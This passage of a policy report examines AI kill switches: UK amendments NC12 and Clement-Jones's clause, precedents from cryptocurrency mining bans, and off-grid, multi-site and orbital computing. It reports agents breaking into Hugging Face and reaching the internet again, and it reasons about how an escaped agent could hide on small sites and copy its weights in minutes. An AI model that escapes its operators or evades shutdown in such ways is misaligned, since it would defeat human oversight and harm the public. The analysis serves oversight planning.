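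*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) still described these measures as proposals on November 12. Some would only require companies to have a kill switch, while others would also let officials order its use. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Fines of this size may be too small to persuade a large operator to obey a shutdown order. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of the cost of delay equates to about $1.5 million a day for a 100 MW data centre. If switching off a running site costs about as much per megawatt, a one-gigawatt campus would lose around $15 million a day by obeying an order, while the fine for disobeying would be at most $2 million a day. A company would also consider lawsuits and its reputation, so the fine would rarely decide the matter alone.

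### Who would have to act

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compare AI kill switches with the emergency systems that stop a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. Such a system typically has a sensor that measures something like pressure, a controller that compares the reading with a fixed limit, and a valve that closes when the reading passes that limit. An AI emergency has no single reading to watch, and the right way to intervene depends on what has gone wrong.

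Feldgoise and colleagues describe several levels at which someone could intervene, from the chips and buildings up to the software and communications that let an AI system act. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and may not be the system's developer. An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. A network company can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

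If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company that serves the model might only need to block an address or restrict an account. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require different companies to coordinate several broader measures at once. Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them. They would also need a way to check that the intervention had worked. In July, even OpenAI could not have identified the source of the incident until about a week after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

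A law that places duties only on developers would leave a large gap, because a developer that rents its computers does not control the breakers, cooling pumps or backup generators. An order to a utility would not shut down a site that has backup power. Once officials know which building to shut down, they would therefore do best to order the data-centre operator to do it. A proposal in the British Parliament would have applied to operators directly.

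### The duties in NC12

The proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's main cyber-security regulations. As introduced, the bill treats a data centre as an essential service if its rated IT load is at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if a company runs it only for its own use.

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed the amendment, New Clause 12 (NC12). On June 2, 2026, he had told MPs that Britain had to plan for two types of national emergency, one involving AI and data centres and the other climate and nature (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Eleven other MPs sponsored NC12: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. The campaign group Control AI also backed it, but the government had not endorsed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to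 shut down rogue AI systems*.

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have allowed the government to make regulations giving the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that it hosts. The government would not have had to make these regulations, but if it did, they would have had to impose duties on the operators of data centres that train, deploy or run AI systems.

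These duties were the most important part of NC12. British ministers can probably already order a shutdown in a serious enough emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act, but that act does not require data centres to install or practise anything in advance.

Operators would have had to install whatever equipment they needed to carry out an order. NC12 left the details to the regulations. Those details would matter on a large campus where, for instance, a switch at the substation would not have been enough without breakers downstream of the batteries in every hall.

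Operators would also have had to provide a secure channel for the minister's instructions. A rogue system might tamper with ordinary networks, and operators would want to be sure that an order was genuine before stopping a site. Regular exercises would have tested whether an order could arrive safely and staff could carry it out. They might also have exposed problems that the plans missed, such as a hall with its own batteries or a breaker that only one engineer knew how to open.

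Under NC12, an operator could not have resumed after a shutdown until it had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Such a rule could be useful, because in early July agents reached the internet again soon after OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. NC12 would not have covered that case, however, because its restart conditions applied only after the government had used its last-resort powers, and OpenAI had paused the tests on its own.

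NC12 would also have affected data centres before they opened. It would have required the minister to publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their existing powers to help operators comply, and required those authorities to take it into account. A council might then have asked for shutdown equipment when it approved a building. Installing the equipment during construction is much cheaper than adding breakers to a data hall already in use. The guidance would have given local planners a clearer reason to consider AI safety than they have now, though guidance alone could not widen their legal powers.

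### Enforcement and review

An operator that failed to meet these duties would have committed an offence. If the minister reasonably believed an operator had committed the offence or might be about to, the regulations could have allowed the minister to close the premises, turn systems off or take "any other action necessary" to control the risk. The minister could also have appointed someone else to use these powers. In practice, that person would need engineers who knew the site, because an outsider may not know which breaker feeds which hall in a large data centre.

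The power to step in deals with an operator that refuses to act, one of the ways shutdown could fail in Colgan and colleagues' account. It might also have allowed officials to stop diesel deliveries or have a utility disconnect the site, if those steps were necessary. But NC12 did not mention utilities or fuel suppliers, or require them to prepare.

The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown, giving reasons, and try to arrange a debate in each house. If the minister stepped in, the operator could also apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. Both reviews came after the event, so neither would have delayed an urgent shutdown.

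The High Court provision applied when the minister stepped in, but not when an operator obeyed an order to shut down. Unless the regulations provided otherwise, an operator that obeyed would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which a court mainly considers whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was right. NC12 therefore gave an operator that resisted a clearer route to compensation than one that cooperated, which is the wrong incentive in an emergency.

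### Which emergencies would qualify

The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

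The minister might not have had to wait for an attack to succeed. The bill's definition of a compromise includes anything that enables unauthorised access to a system, so a serious opening for an attack might have been enough. An agent that had already broken into hospitals and utilities would probably have easily met this part of the test.

Another part of the wording was much narrower, covering only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype with no customers, so a similar model in a British data centre would not have qualified. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario would probably not have qualified either, because a firm trains it for its own commercial operations.

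This makes one of the arguments for NC12 hard to accept. According to Computer Weekly, Control AI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said NC12 would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. But a system in development is not normally available to the public or to essential services. Operators of training sites would still have had to install shutdown equipment and hold exercises, but the minister would have had no power to use that equipment.

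It is also unclear whether NC12 would have covered data centres below 1 MW, because it borrowed the bill's definition of a data centre but did not mention the capacity threshold. In committee, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said that the bill used capacity as a proxy for how essential a data centre is, and that rules on critical suppliers would cover some of the smaller sites, according to Parallel Parliament. A 1 MW site could power about 700 H100s at 1.4 kW each, enough to run many copies of a model. An escaped agent might well use several such sites rather than one large campus.

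### From the Commons to the Lords

MPs debated NC12 and many other amendments on June 16, 2026, but did not vote on NC12. They voted on three others, rejected them all, and then passed the bill without a formal vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the House of Lords without a shutdown power for AI.

The *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026) includes a revised version proposed in August by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. His clause keeps the provisions on equipment, secure channels, exercises and restart conditions, but extends them to "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. Officials would therefore have a prepared contact at the company that runs the model as well as at the building that houses it, which matters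 when a narrower measure, such as stopping one model, would be enough.

The clause also adds criminal penalties. An operator or provider that failed in its duties could face an unlimited fine, and an individual could go to prison for up to two years. The threat of prison would probably deter managers even at a very large company that can treat a fine as a business cost.

The Lords version closes part of the gap in the trigger by covering emergencies caused by any AI system operating from a data centre, whether or not the public can use it. But the minister could order the shutdown of an individual AI system only if its provider had deployed it on a substantial scale. For an unreleased model or a firm's private agent, the minister could order only the data centre to shut down, which could stop a lot of unrelated work in a building with many tenants.

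The August text also contains a drafting mistake. Clement-Jones inserted a subsection on penalties and renumbered the later ones without updating all the cross-references. Read literally, the clause now applies the right to go to the High Court to the criminal penalties instead of the minister's power to step in. Parliament's drafters could fix this easily, but would have to do so before anyone relied on the clause.

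Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment that would bring a data centre of any size within the bill if Ofcom, the communications regulator, thought that an incident there would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life, according to UK Parliament. This would be more flexible than a threshold in megawatts. But Ofcom would have to know about the site first, and it might not notice a few racks that normally do unimportant work until an agent was running on them.

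A Lords Grand Committee can amend a bill only if nobody objects, so the government's opposition was enough to keep Clement-Jones's clause out of the bill there. Peers can propose it again at a later stage, when the whole House can vote. The bill had not become law by October 30, when a minister wrote to the Lords Constitution Committee about it, according to UK Parliament.

### The government's alternative

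The government has proposed broader powers of its own that do not mention a kill switch. The bill already lets ministers give directions to regulated companies when national security is at risk. Under amendments in the *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026), ministers could also direct other companies that carry out essential activities, or that supply goods or services whose loss might disrupt those activities.

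A further amendment would let ministers restrict what such companies buy or use. For example, they might order a hospital or an electricity company to stop using a particular AI service, or to disable equipment that depends on it. The supplier could be anywhere in the world. Such an order could disconnect the AI system from the places where it could do most harm, but would not switch it off.

These powers might reach some of the suppliers that NC12 left out. Electricity companies carry on an essential activity, and a company that delivers diesel to data centres might count as a supplier of essential goods. Ministers would first have to name or describe such companies in regulations. In an urgent case the regulations could take effect before Parliament approved them, but would lapse after 28 days without its approval. It is uncertain whether a court would accept a direction requiring a utility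 to cut off a data centre, because the amendments do not specifically provide for this.

The table compares the powers that NC12, Clement-Jones and the government proposed.

| | NC12 | Clement-Jones's clause | Government's national-security directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may give the order | Secretary of State | Secretary of State | Secretary of State or Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, another senior minister |
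| Trigger | Catastrophic risk from an AI system available to the public or essential services | Catastrophic risk from any AI system running in a data centre | A risk to national security connected with important computer systems |
| Who must act | Data-centre operators | Data-centre operators and AI providers | Regulated companies, and others that ministers name in regulations |
| Equipment and drills | Required in advance | Required in advance | None specifically for AI shutdowns |
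| Review | Report to Parliament; High Court if the minister steps in | The same, once the drafting is corrected | Mainly judicial review |
| Status | MPs did not vote on it | Not in the bill as of August | Partly in the bill, partly in amendments |

The directions would cover more companies and more kinds of threat, but nobody would have rehearsed an AI shutdown. An operator that first hears from a minister during an emergency would still have to check that the order is genuine, work out which data halls to stop and find staff to do it.

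On October 19 the government also proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause from about the same time that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. OpenAI was slow to detect its agents in July, which suggests that better information might save more time than a faster way to shut systems down.

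### Who should hold the power

Supporters of a government power to shut down AI systems argue that a company should not be the only one able to stop a system that threatens the public. Miotti said that Britain is not truly sovereign on AI if it "can't pull the plug" on threats within its borders. The developer or operator usually knows the system best and can act fastest, but it may be reluctant to lose revenue or may not realise that it has lost control. A minister has no revenue to protect and must answer to Parliament.

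One objection is also based on sovereignty. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Most high-performance AI computing is in the United States, so a British minister can't easily shut down a data centre in Virginia. A British kill switch can't keep a foreign service running either. During the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, pointed out that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

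Others worry about how much discretion ministers would have. Smith describes the government's proposed powers to inspect and test AI companies as very broad. A power to shut down a data centre would be more severe, because a minister who acted on a false alarm, or for political reasons, could stop a lawful business within minutes. NC12's high threshold would make this less likely, but a minister with "reasonable grounds to believe" could still be wrong when the evidence is incomplete and the people who understand it best work for the company.

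Requiring a judge's approval first would be a stronger safeguard, but preparing the case could take hours that officials may not have. NC12 let the minister act immediately and involved the court only afterwards. The Lords Constitution Committee also wants stronger review of the government's directions. On its recommendation, Clement-Jones proposed letting companies appeal to a tribunal against penalties for disobeying a direction. The tribunal would decide whether the penalty was right as well as whether it was lawful.

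A technical body could make some of these decisions instead of politicians. NC12 allowed the minister to designate someone else to intervene, and Clement-Jones has separately proposed standards, inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Specialists might be better than a minister at judging whether an agent was out of control and whether stopping one model would be enough. But they would be less accountable to voters, and a minister would probably want the final say over a decision that could shut down a hospital's computers along with the agent.

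## What happened when governments cut power to cryptocurrency miners?

No government is known to have stopped an AI system by cutting its electricity, but several have shut down cryptocurrency miners this way. Like an AI data centre, a cryptocurrency mine runs chips around the clock and turns nearly all of its electricity into heat. In Bitcoin mining, specialised computers compete to guess the answer to a puzzle, and each guess is called a hash. The first miner to find an answer adds a block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and earns new coins. The combined speed of all the machines is the network's hashrate, which analysts give in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

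### China's ban in 2021

China's share of the world's bitcoin mining was shrinking before the national ban. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) estimates that it fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. The figures come from four mining pools, groups of miners who combine their work and share the rewards. Pool operators can see roughly where their members connect from, and the four pools accounted for about 37% of the network's hashrate.

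The orders came from several levels of government. Inner Mongolia, which was missing its energy targets, told mines to close by the end of April 2021. On May 21 China's Financial Stability and Development Committee, a senior government body, called for a crackdown on mining and trading. Provinces with many mines acted in June. On June 18 Sichuan ordered the closure of 26 suspected mines within two days and told power companies to stop supplying any mines they found. In September national agencies published a notice that banned new mines and required existing ones to close over time.

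The worldwide hashrate fell to 57.47 EH/s on June 27, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By December 21 it was back to 193.64 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.11 EH/s.

These figures imply a fall of about 70%, which is more than China's estimated 46% share can explain. Part of the difference is probably noise, because analysts infer the daily hashrate from how quickly miners happen to find blocks. The four pools may also have had too few Chinese members to be representative.

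The network recovered within six months partly because miners took their machines abroad. The United States' share of the hashrate rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 37.84% in January 2022. Many Chinese miners were already used to moving. Rauchs found that they took their equipment from Xinjiang, where they mostly used coal power, to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 rainy season. Miners who kept running also earned more coins, because the Bitcoin network pays out about the same number however many machines compete for them.

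### The mines that stayed

The pools' data showed no mining in China in July and August 2021. In September they showed 30.47 EH/s there, or 22.29% of the world total, and in January 2022 China still had 21.11%. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance concludes that a large underground industry had formed, mostly at small, scattered sites, some of which used off-grid electricity.

The researchers doubt that China's mining industry really vanished and came back, because nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. Many miners probably never stopped. They first hid behind foreign proxy servers, which made them appear to be in another country, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. A nearby server is more profitable because a block that arrives late may earn nothing. Proxy servers probably also explain why the data show 3.06% of mining in Germany and 1.97%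 in Ireland, where the researchers know of no significant mines.

The 21% is therefore a rough estimate. It would be too low if some Chinese miners were still using foreign proxies, and too high if the pools that shared data were unusually popular in China. On these figures, the ban more than halved China's share, but an official relying on the pools' data in August would have thought it had worked completely.

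The hidden mines may have drawn about 2 gigawatts, nearly twice the IT load at New Carlisle. This estimate is based on China's share in January, which corresponds to about 40 EH/s, and a rough guess that machines of that time used 50 joules per trillion hashes. That much demand could go unnoticed if it were spread over hundreds of small sites, even in a country whose government controls the power companies.

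### Kazakhstan

Many of the miners who left China went to Kazakhstan, which had 18.10% of the world's hashrate by August 2021. Power shortages followed, and repeated outages late in the year forced miners to suspend work. The national grid operator then cut off their supply for the last week of January 2022. The government also raised taxes on mining and began to close unregistered mines.

Kazakhstan's share of global mining fell to 13.22% in January, mainly because mining grew faster elsewhere. Its own hashrate fell by only about 9% from its October peak, to 24.79 EH/s, and was still higher than in August. The drop in share therefore exaggerates the effect of the power cut, and the monthly figures are too coarse to isolate that effect.

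A week-long internet shutdown during political unrest that January also stopped miners from working. Mining needs very little data, but machines must stay connected to their pool to earn anything.

### Québec's separate tariff

Québec let its miners stay but made them a separate class of electricity customer. By June 2018 the public utility, Hydro-Québec, had requests for more than 18,000 MW, according to Mondaq's *Hydro-Québec's New Framework for Digital Currency Miners*. It could not serve them in order of arrival without endangering the grid. It asked the province's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, to let it suspend new requests. It also wanted to charge existing customers who switched to mining a price meant to deter the switch, according to Langlois' *Cryptocurrency Mining*. The regulator approved the new class in April 2019.

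The class covers customers with at least 50 kW of mining equipment, and Hydro-Québec's *Rate CB* says that such a project needs the provincial government's authorisation before it can sign up. Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026) sets out the current terms beside proposed changes. The main ones, in Canadian dollars, are:

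- **Curtailment:** With two hours' notice, Hydro-Québec can limit a miner to 5% of its highest demand in the past 12 months. It can do this for up to 300 hours a year.
- **Ignoring a curtailment:** Electricity above the limit costs $1 per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4.324 cents for a large miner's authorised use.
- **Unauthorised mining:** Electricity for mining that Hydro-Québec has not authorised costs 18.767 cents. The utility wants to raise this to 50 cents.

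During a curtailment, a miner with a peak demand of 10 MW would have to drop to 0.5 MW. If it ignored every curtailment in a year, it would pay $2.85 million for the excess electricity, which would normally cost about $123,000. The tariff relies on this charge to make miners switch off. If Hydro-Québec can't reach the customer's representative, it treats the customer as having refused to curtail.

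The higher price for unauthorised mining also gives customers a reason to declare what their computers do. Under Hydro-Québec's conditions of service, customers that requested a connection for another purpose may also owe more for the connection work if the utility discovers within five years that they are mining.

Québec now wants to extend this approach to data centres. *Nouveau tarif CD applicable aux centres de données* (Hydro-Québec, 2026) proposes a separate electricity tariff for data centres of at least 5 MW. According to the Lethbridge Herald (2026), data centres would pay about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour and miners 19.5 cents. Large miners now pay about 7 cents, including the charge for peak demand.

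The provincial government had issued two decrees supporting Hydro-Québec's proposed price increases for cryptocurrency miners and data centres. Two mining companies, Hive and Bitfarms (2026), told the Superior Court that the decree on mining was meant to drive their industry out of Québec. The court annulled both decrees on October 26, according to Droit-inc's *Jusqu’où Québec peut-il guider la Régie de l’énergie?* (2026). The law lets the government tell the regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, about its economic, social and environmental concerns, but the judge found that it had gone further by indicating a minimum price for miners and a method for setting the data-centre price. Hydro-Québec is still seeking the increases, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026). The Régie's *Liste des pièces du projet R-4333-2026* (2026) shows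 that hearings continue in December.

British Columbia goes further by distinguishing between kinds of data centre. Hydro-Québec reports that from 2026 British Columbia is reserving 300 MW for data centres that specialise in AI and 100 MW for other data centres, and will allocate the power in auctions that exclude miners. Officials must decide which data centres specialise in AI, and a safety condition on grid connections would need a similar distinction.

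### How officials find undeclared miners

Some miners steal electricity, and utilities can find them by comparing the power flowing into a neighbourhood with the total on its customers' meters. Miners who pay are harder to find, because searching utility records for large, constant loads also flags many ordinary businesses.

Other clues help to narrow the search. Mining machines have loud fans, so neighbours complain, and Inner Mongolia set up a hotline for reporting suspected mines. In May 2021 British police raided an industrial unit near Birmingham after a drone detected heat from it. They expected a cannabis farm and found about 100 mining computers running on stolen electricity. Officials can also look for internet traffic to known mining pools, but this would not help them find a secret AI training site, which would not connect to one.

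Large mines are easier to count. By early 2024, the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, had identified 137 American mines and had capacity figures for 101 of them. Those 101 averaged about 100 MW, so we can learn little about small mines from their total of 10,275 MW. The agency then tried to require mining companies to report their electricity use in an emergency survey. An industry group and a mining company sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had collected. The agency could easily find large mines, but it lacked a secure legal basis for making their owners report quickly.

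### What carries over to AI

Mining machines are easier to move than an AI training cluster. Each makes its guesses independently, so a machine that stops loses only the time it is off. The table compares mining with the two main uses of AI chips.

| | Bitcoin mining | Frontier training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Small machines, usually with their own fans | Thousands of chips in dense, liquid-cooled racks | One chip or a group of chips for each copy of the model |
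| Network | A little data to and from a pool | Very fast links between all the chips | Fast links within each group, and an ordinary connection to users |
| Effect of a power cut | Lost mining time | Delay, and loss of work since the last checkpoint | Users lose service unless another site takes over |
| Needed to resume elsewhere | The machines and spare power | The checkpoint and another large cluster | A copy of the model and some free chips |

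A power cut would probably disrupt frontier training more than it disrupted cryptocurrency mining in China. Miners could truck their machines to wherever there was spare power. A developer that lost its main campus would need another site with dense cooling and fast links, and building one takes years. American export controls also limit where the chips can go. But a developer with a second large cluster could resume from a checkpoint much sooner.

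Québec's curtailment rules would be easy to apply to AI training but would barely slow it. A site running at 5% power for 300 hours a year would lose about 3% of its computing time. The penalty for ignoring a curtailment might also be too low to deter developers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay at a 100 MW data centre would cost $550 million, which works out at about 63 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Québec's penalty of one Canadian dollar per kilowatt-hour is worth only slightly more, so a developer in a hurry might pay it and keep training. Miners are much more sensitive to price, and Hive and Bitfarms object to charges less than a fifth as high.

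The survival of small mines is more relevant to inference. China's underground miners show that small sites can stay hidden even under a national ban, as Koopmanschap and Barten would expect. An escaped agent on small sites could also move much faster than a mine, because nobody would have to transport hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy in about 13 minutes. The copy would still need free chips at its destination, so an agent that needed only a few servers could replace a lost site much more easily than a company could replace a campus serving millions of users.

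Two features of bitcoin have no close equivalent in AI training or inference. Anyone can estimate the world's hashrate from bitcoin's public record, so observers could see the effect of China's ban within days. No public record shows how much AI computing the world is doing, so a government that cut power to AI sites might not know how much had restarted elsewhere. Bitcoin also automatically gave the departing miners' share of the rewards to the miners who kept running. An AI developer might gain customers when a rival lost power, but it would first need enough spare chips to serve them.

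## Will AI stay dependent on large, grid-connected sites?

Officials have the most leverage through power and water over a large campus that draws electricity from the public grid. A developer can escape some of that leverage by generating its own power, spreading a training run over several sites or moving to another country. A few companies also want to put computers in orbit. More efficient chips and algorithms let small sites do work that once needed a campus.

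### Power plants at the data centre

Since early 2025, American developers have rushed to build gas-fired power plants beside their data centres instead of waiting years for a grid connection. By October 2026 they had announced more than 100 of these plants, totalling over 115 gigawatts, more than twice California's peak demand, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Only 4.9 gigawatts were operating, and 15.8 gigawatts were under construction. Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit that tracks energy projects, counts 189 gigawatts. Its researcher Jenny Martos, quoted in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026), says it is "nearly impossible" to guess which proposals have a real chance.

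Developers plan to power perhaps a quarter to a third of new American data-centre capacity on site. In June 2026, Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* reported that sites planning their own power made up more than 25% of all planned data-centre capacity. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) cites a consultancy's forecast that on-site plants will serve 22.5 gigawatts of data-centre demand between 2026 and 2030, about 36% of what developers add. Frontier developers are prominent buyers. OpenAI and Anthropic have leased more than 10 gigawatts of on-site power between them, and OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run 1.4 gigawatts of computers on more than 500 gas engines, according to SemiAnalysis.

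Business Report's *Data centers need power now. Natural gas is filling the gap* notes that developers can build these plants without approval from a utility or grid operator. Some states have removed other steps. Ohio now approves the plants within 45 days, with no public notice or hearing. Strict rules for grid customers may also lead developers to avoid the grid, and Thomas suggests that Texas's Senate Bill 6 did so.

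An off-grid site still needs fuel, and most of it arrives through a pipeline. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have supplied a 2.45-gigawatt plant for OpenAI and Oracle, so Thomas expects the project to miss its 2027 opening date. A pipeline could also be a point of control in an emergency. A one-gigawatt plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns roughly 240,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, far too much to store without a large liquefaction plant. Meta's site at Bowling Green, Ohio, will have 678 megawatt-hours of batteries beside a 350-megawatt power plant, enough to replace the plant's full output for about two hours.

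Closing a gas valve could therefore stop some off-grid sites sooner than cutting grid power would stop a site with full diesel tanks. Closing the valve would not work at a site that also has diesel generators or a grid connection. Officials would also need a legal ground for ordering the pipeline company to close it, which would be about as hard to establish as one for ordering an electric utility to cut power. Fuel contracts add little control where many producers sell gas, though a seller could agree in advance to stop deliveries in an AI emergency.

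Air permits have delayed some projects. In New Jersey, Nebius has struggled to get one for a 400 MW plant that it needs for seven of the nine batches of computing it owes Microsoft. But xAI has shown that a company can run turbines before it is settled whether they need a permit. It installed turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, between August and December 2025 and had at least 27 there by April 2026, according to a lawsuit by the civil-rights group NAACP. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that on October 30, 2026, a judge rejected xAI's argument that turbines on trailers are "mobile" and need no permit, but had not yet ruled on a request to stop them.

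Mississippi's regulators had said xAI's turbines needed no permit, and the US Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit on national-security grounds, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The company now says it will replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year (Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026)).

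Equipment makers may control the pace more than regulators do. Three companies make about 80% of the largest and most efficient gas turbines. One of them, GE Vernova, had 116 gigawatts of orders and reservations in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). By October it expected to end the year with at least 130 gigawatts under contract (dpa-AFX, *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger*, 2026). Two-thirds of the developers planning American gas projects have not said who will make their turbines (Grist).

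AI developers get round this shortage by buying other generating equipment, including truck-mounted generators and refurbished Boeing 747 engines. National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze* describes Anthropic's reported agreement to pay $3.4 billion to take over another company's order for up to 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators. Even so, five manufacturers account for 94% of the on-site equipment that Thomas identified. A developer that goes off-grid therefore depends on a few manufacturers instead of one local utility, but mostly until delivery, after which it needs them only for parts and repairs.

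Most off-grid sites will probably join the grid eventually. Gas plants are typically down for a third or more of the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so an off-grid site needs spare generators. On-site power suits large training campuses in particular because training tolerates interruptions better than a service with paying users does. Meta plans to run its El Paso site off-grid for five years and may then connect the plant to the utility. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that local opposition and doubts about reliability are holding back the largest projects.

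Developers also still prefer the grid where it has spare capacity. Amazon built its New Carlisle campus without new power plants or high-voltage lines and calls this its preferred model, but it has trouble finding more sites like it (Cleanview's *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers*). Thomas expects 5 to 13 gigawatts of on-site capacity by the end of 2027. Data centres already operating in the United States total 65 gigawatts, so the grid will supply most of them for years. The exceptions are likely to include some of the largest training sites, which may open before any grid authority has a say.

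### Training across several sites

A developer can also divide one training run between campuses. In the usual arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their updates. The cost of doing this depends mainly on how much data they have to exchange:

*data rate* = *parameters* × *bits per parameter* / *time between exchanges*

For a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, each exchange of updates involves 16 trillion bits. If the sites exchange updates once a second, each must send 16 terabits per second, which would use much of the capacity of a modern long-distance pair of optical fibres. A company like Google can afford links of that size, but few others own them. Distance adds little delay, since a signal in a fibre travels 1,000 kilometres in about five milliseconds.

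The sites need far less bandwidth if they exchange updates less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that eight groups of chips could train a small language model well while communicating 500 times less than usual. At that rate, the example needs an average of 32 gigabits per second, or 8 if the sites also compress each number from 16 bits to 4. A business can lease a connection like that from an ordinary network company. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the run may need more computing to reach the same result. Because the test used a small model, it does not show how large this penalty would be at the frontier.

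Scher and Thiergart expect developers to keep using a few large sites if nobody restricts them, because that is simpler. A government that was secretly breaking an agreement would have good reason to spread the work, and they conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They also propose slow external connections, which would block the first of these methods more reliably than the second.

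When a developer is operating legally, spreading a training run across several sites mostly weakens officials' ability to stop it. If four equal campuses share the work, cutting supply to one might slow the run by a quarter, and officials would have to deal with up to four utilities to halt it. The campuses would still be easy to find. Even if a one-gigawatt run were split equally across ten sites, each would need 100 MW, well above the minimum size that satellite analysts can recognise.

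### Moving to another state or country

Developers already move around the United States in search of power. Utilities in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, where Amazon used to build nearly all its American data centres, ran short of power within two years of one another. Amazon has since begun development in 13 new states, which account for 27 of the 44 gigawatts it is now developing, according to Cleanview's *Amazon is building 44 GW of data centers* (2026). Five states have 83% of the proposed on-site capacity, and Thomas finds that the leading ones offer nearby gas and rules that favour rapid construction. A state that acted alone in imposing safety conditions could therefore lose projects to its neighbours.

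Moving abroad is harder for AI developers than for bitcoin miners, because a training campus takes far longer to replace than a mine. In March 2026, almost 90% of the world's planned on-site gas projects for data centres were in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). This suggests that developers who can't get a grid connection usually build their own power plant before they consider moving abroad.

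Some large projects are going abroad anyway. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, on a campus that could grow to five gigawatts. The local government has at least as much control over the site's power supply as an American state would have over one at home. American regulators have no control over it, so American officials would have to rely on export controls, which work best before the chips arrive.

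### Computers in orbit

A data centre in orbit would need no grid connection, gas or water. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with a single H100 chip in November 2025, while a campus on the ground can hold hundreds of thousands of chips. In January 2026 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites.

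Cooling is difficult in orbit because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. A radiator panel at 60°C that emits from both sides gets rid of about 1.25 kW per square metre, ignoring the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. A 100 MW data centre would need about 80,000 square metres of radiators, plus roughly 250,000 square metres of solar panels if they turned 30% of the sunlight into electricity. An operator could divide this area among thousands of satellites, but that would suit inference better than training, which needs very fast links between chips.

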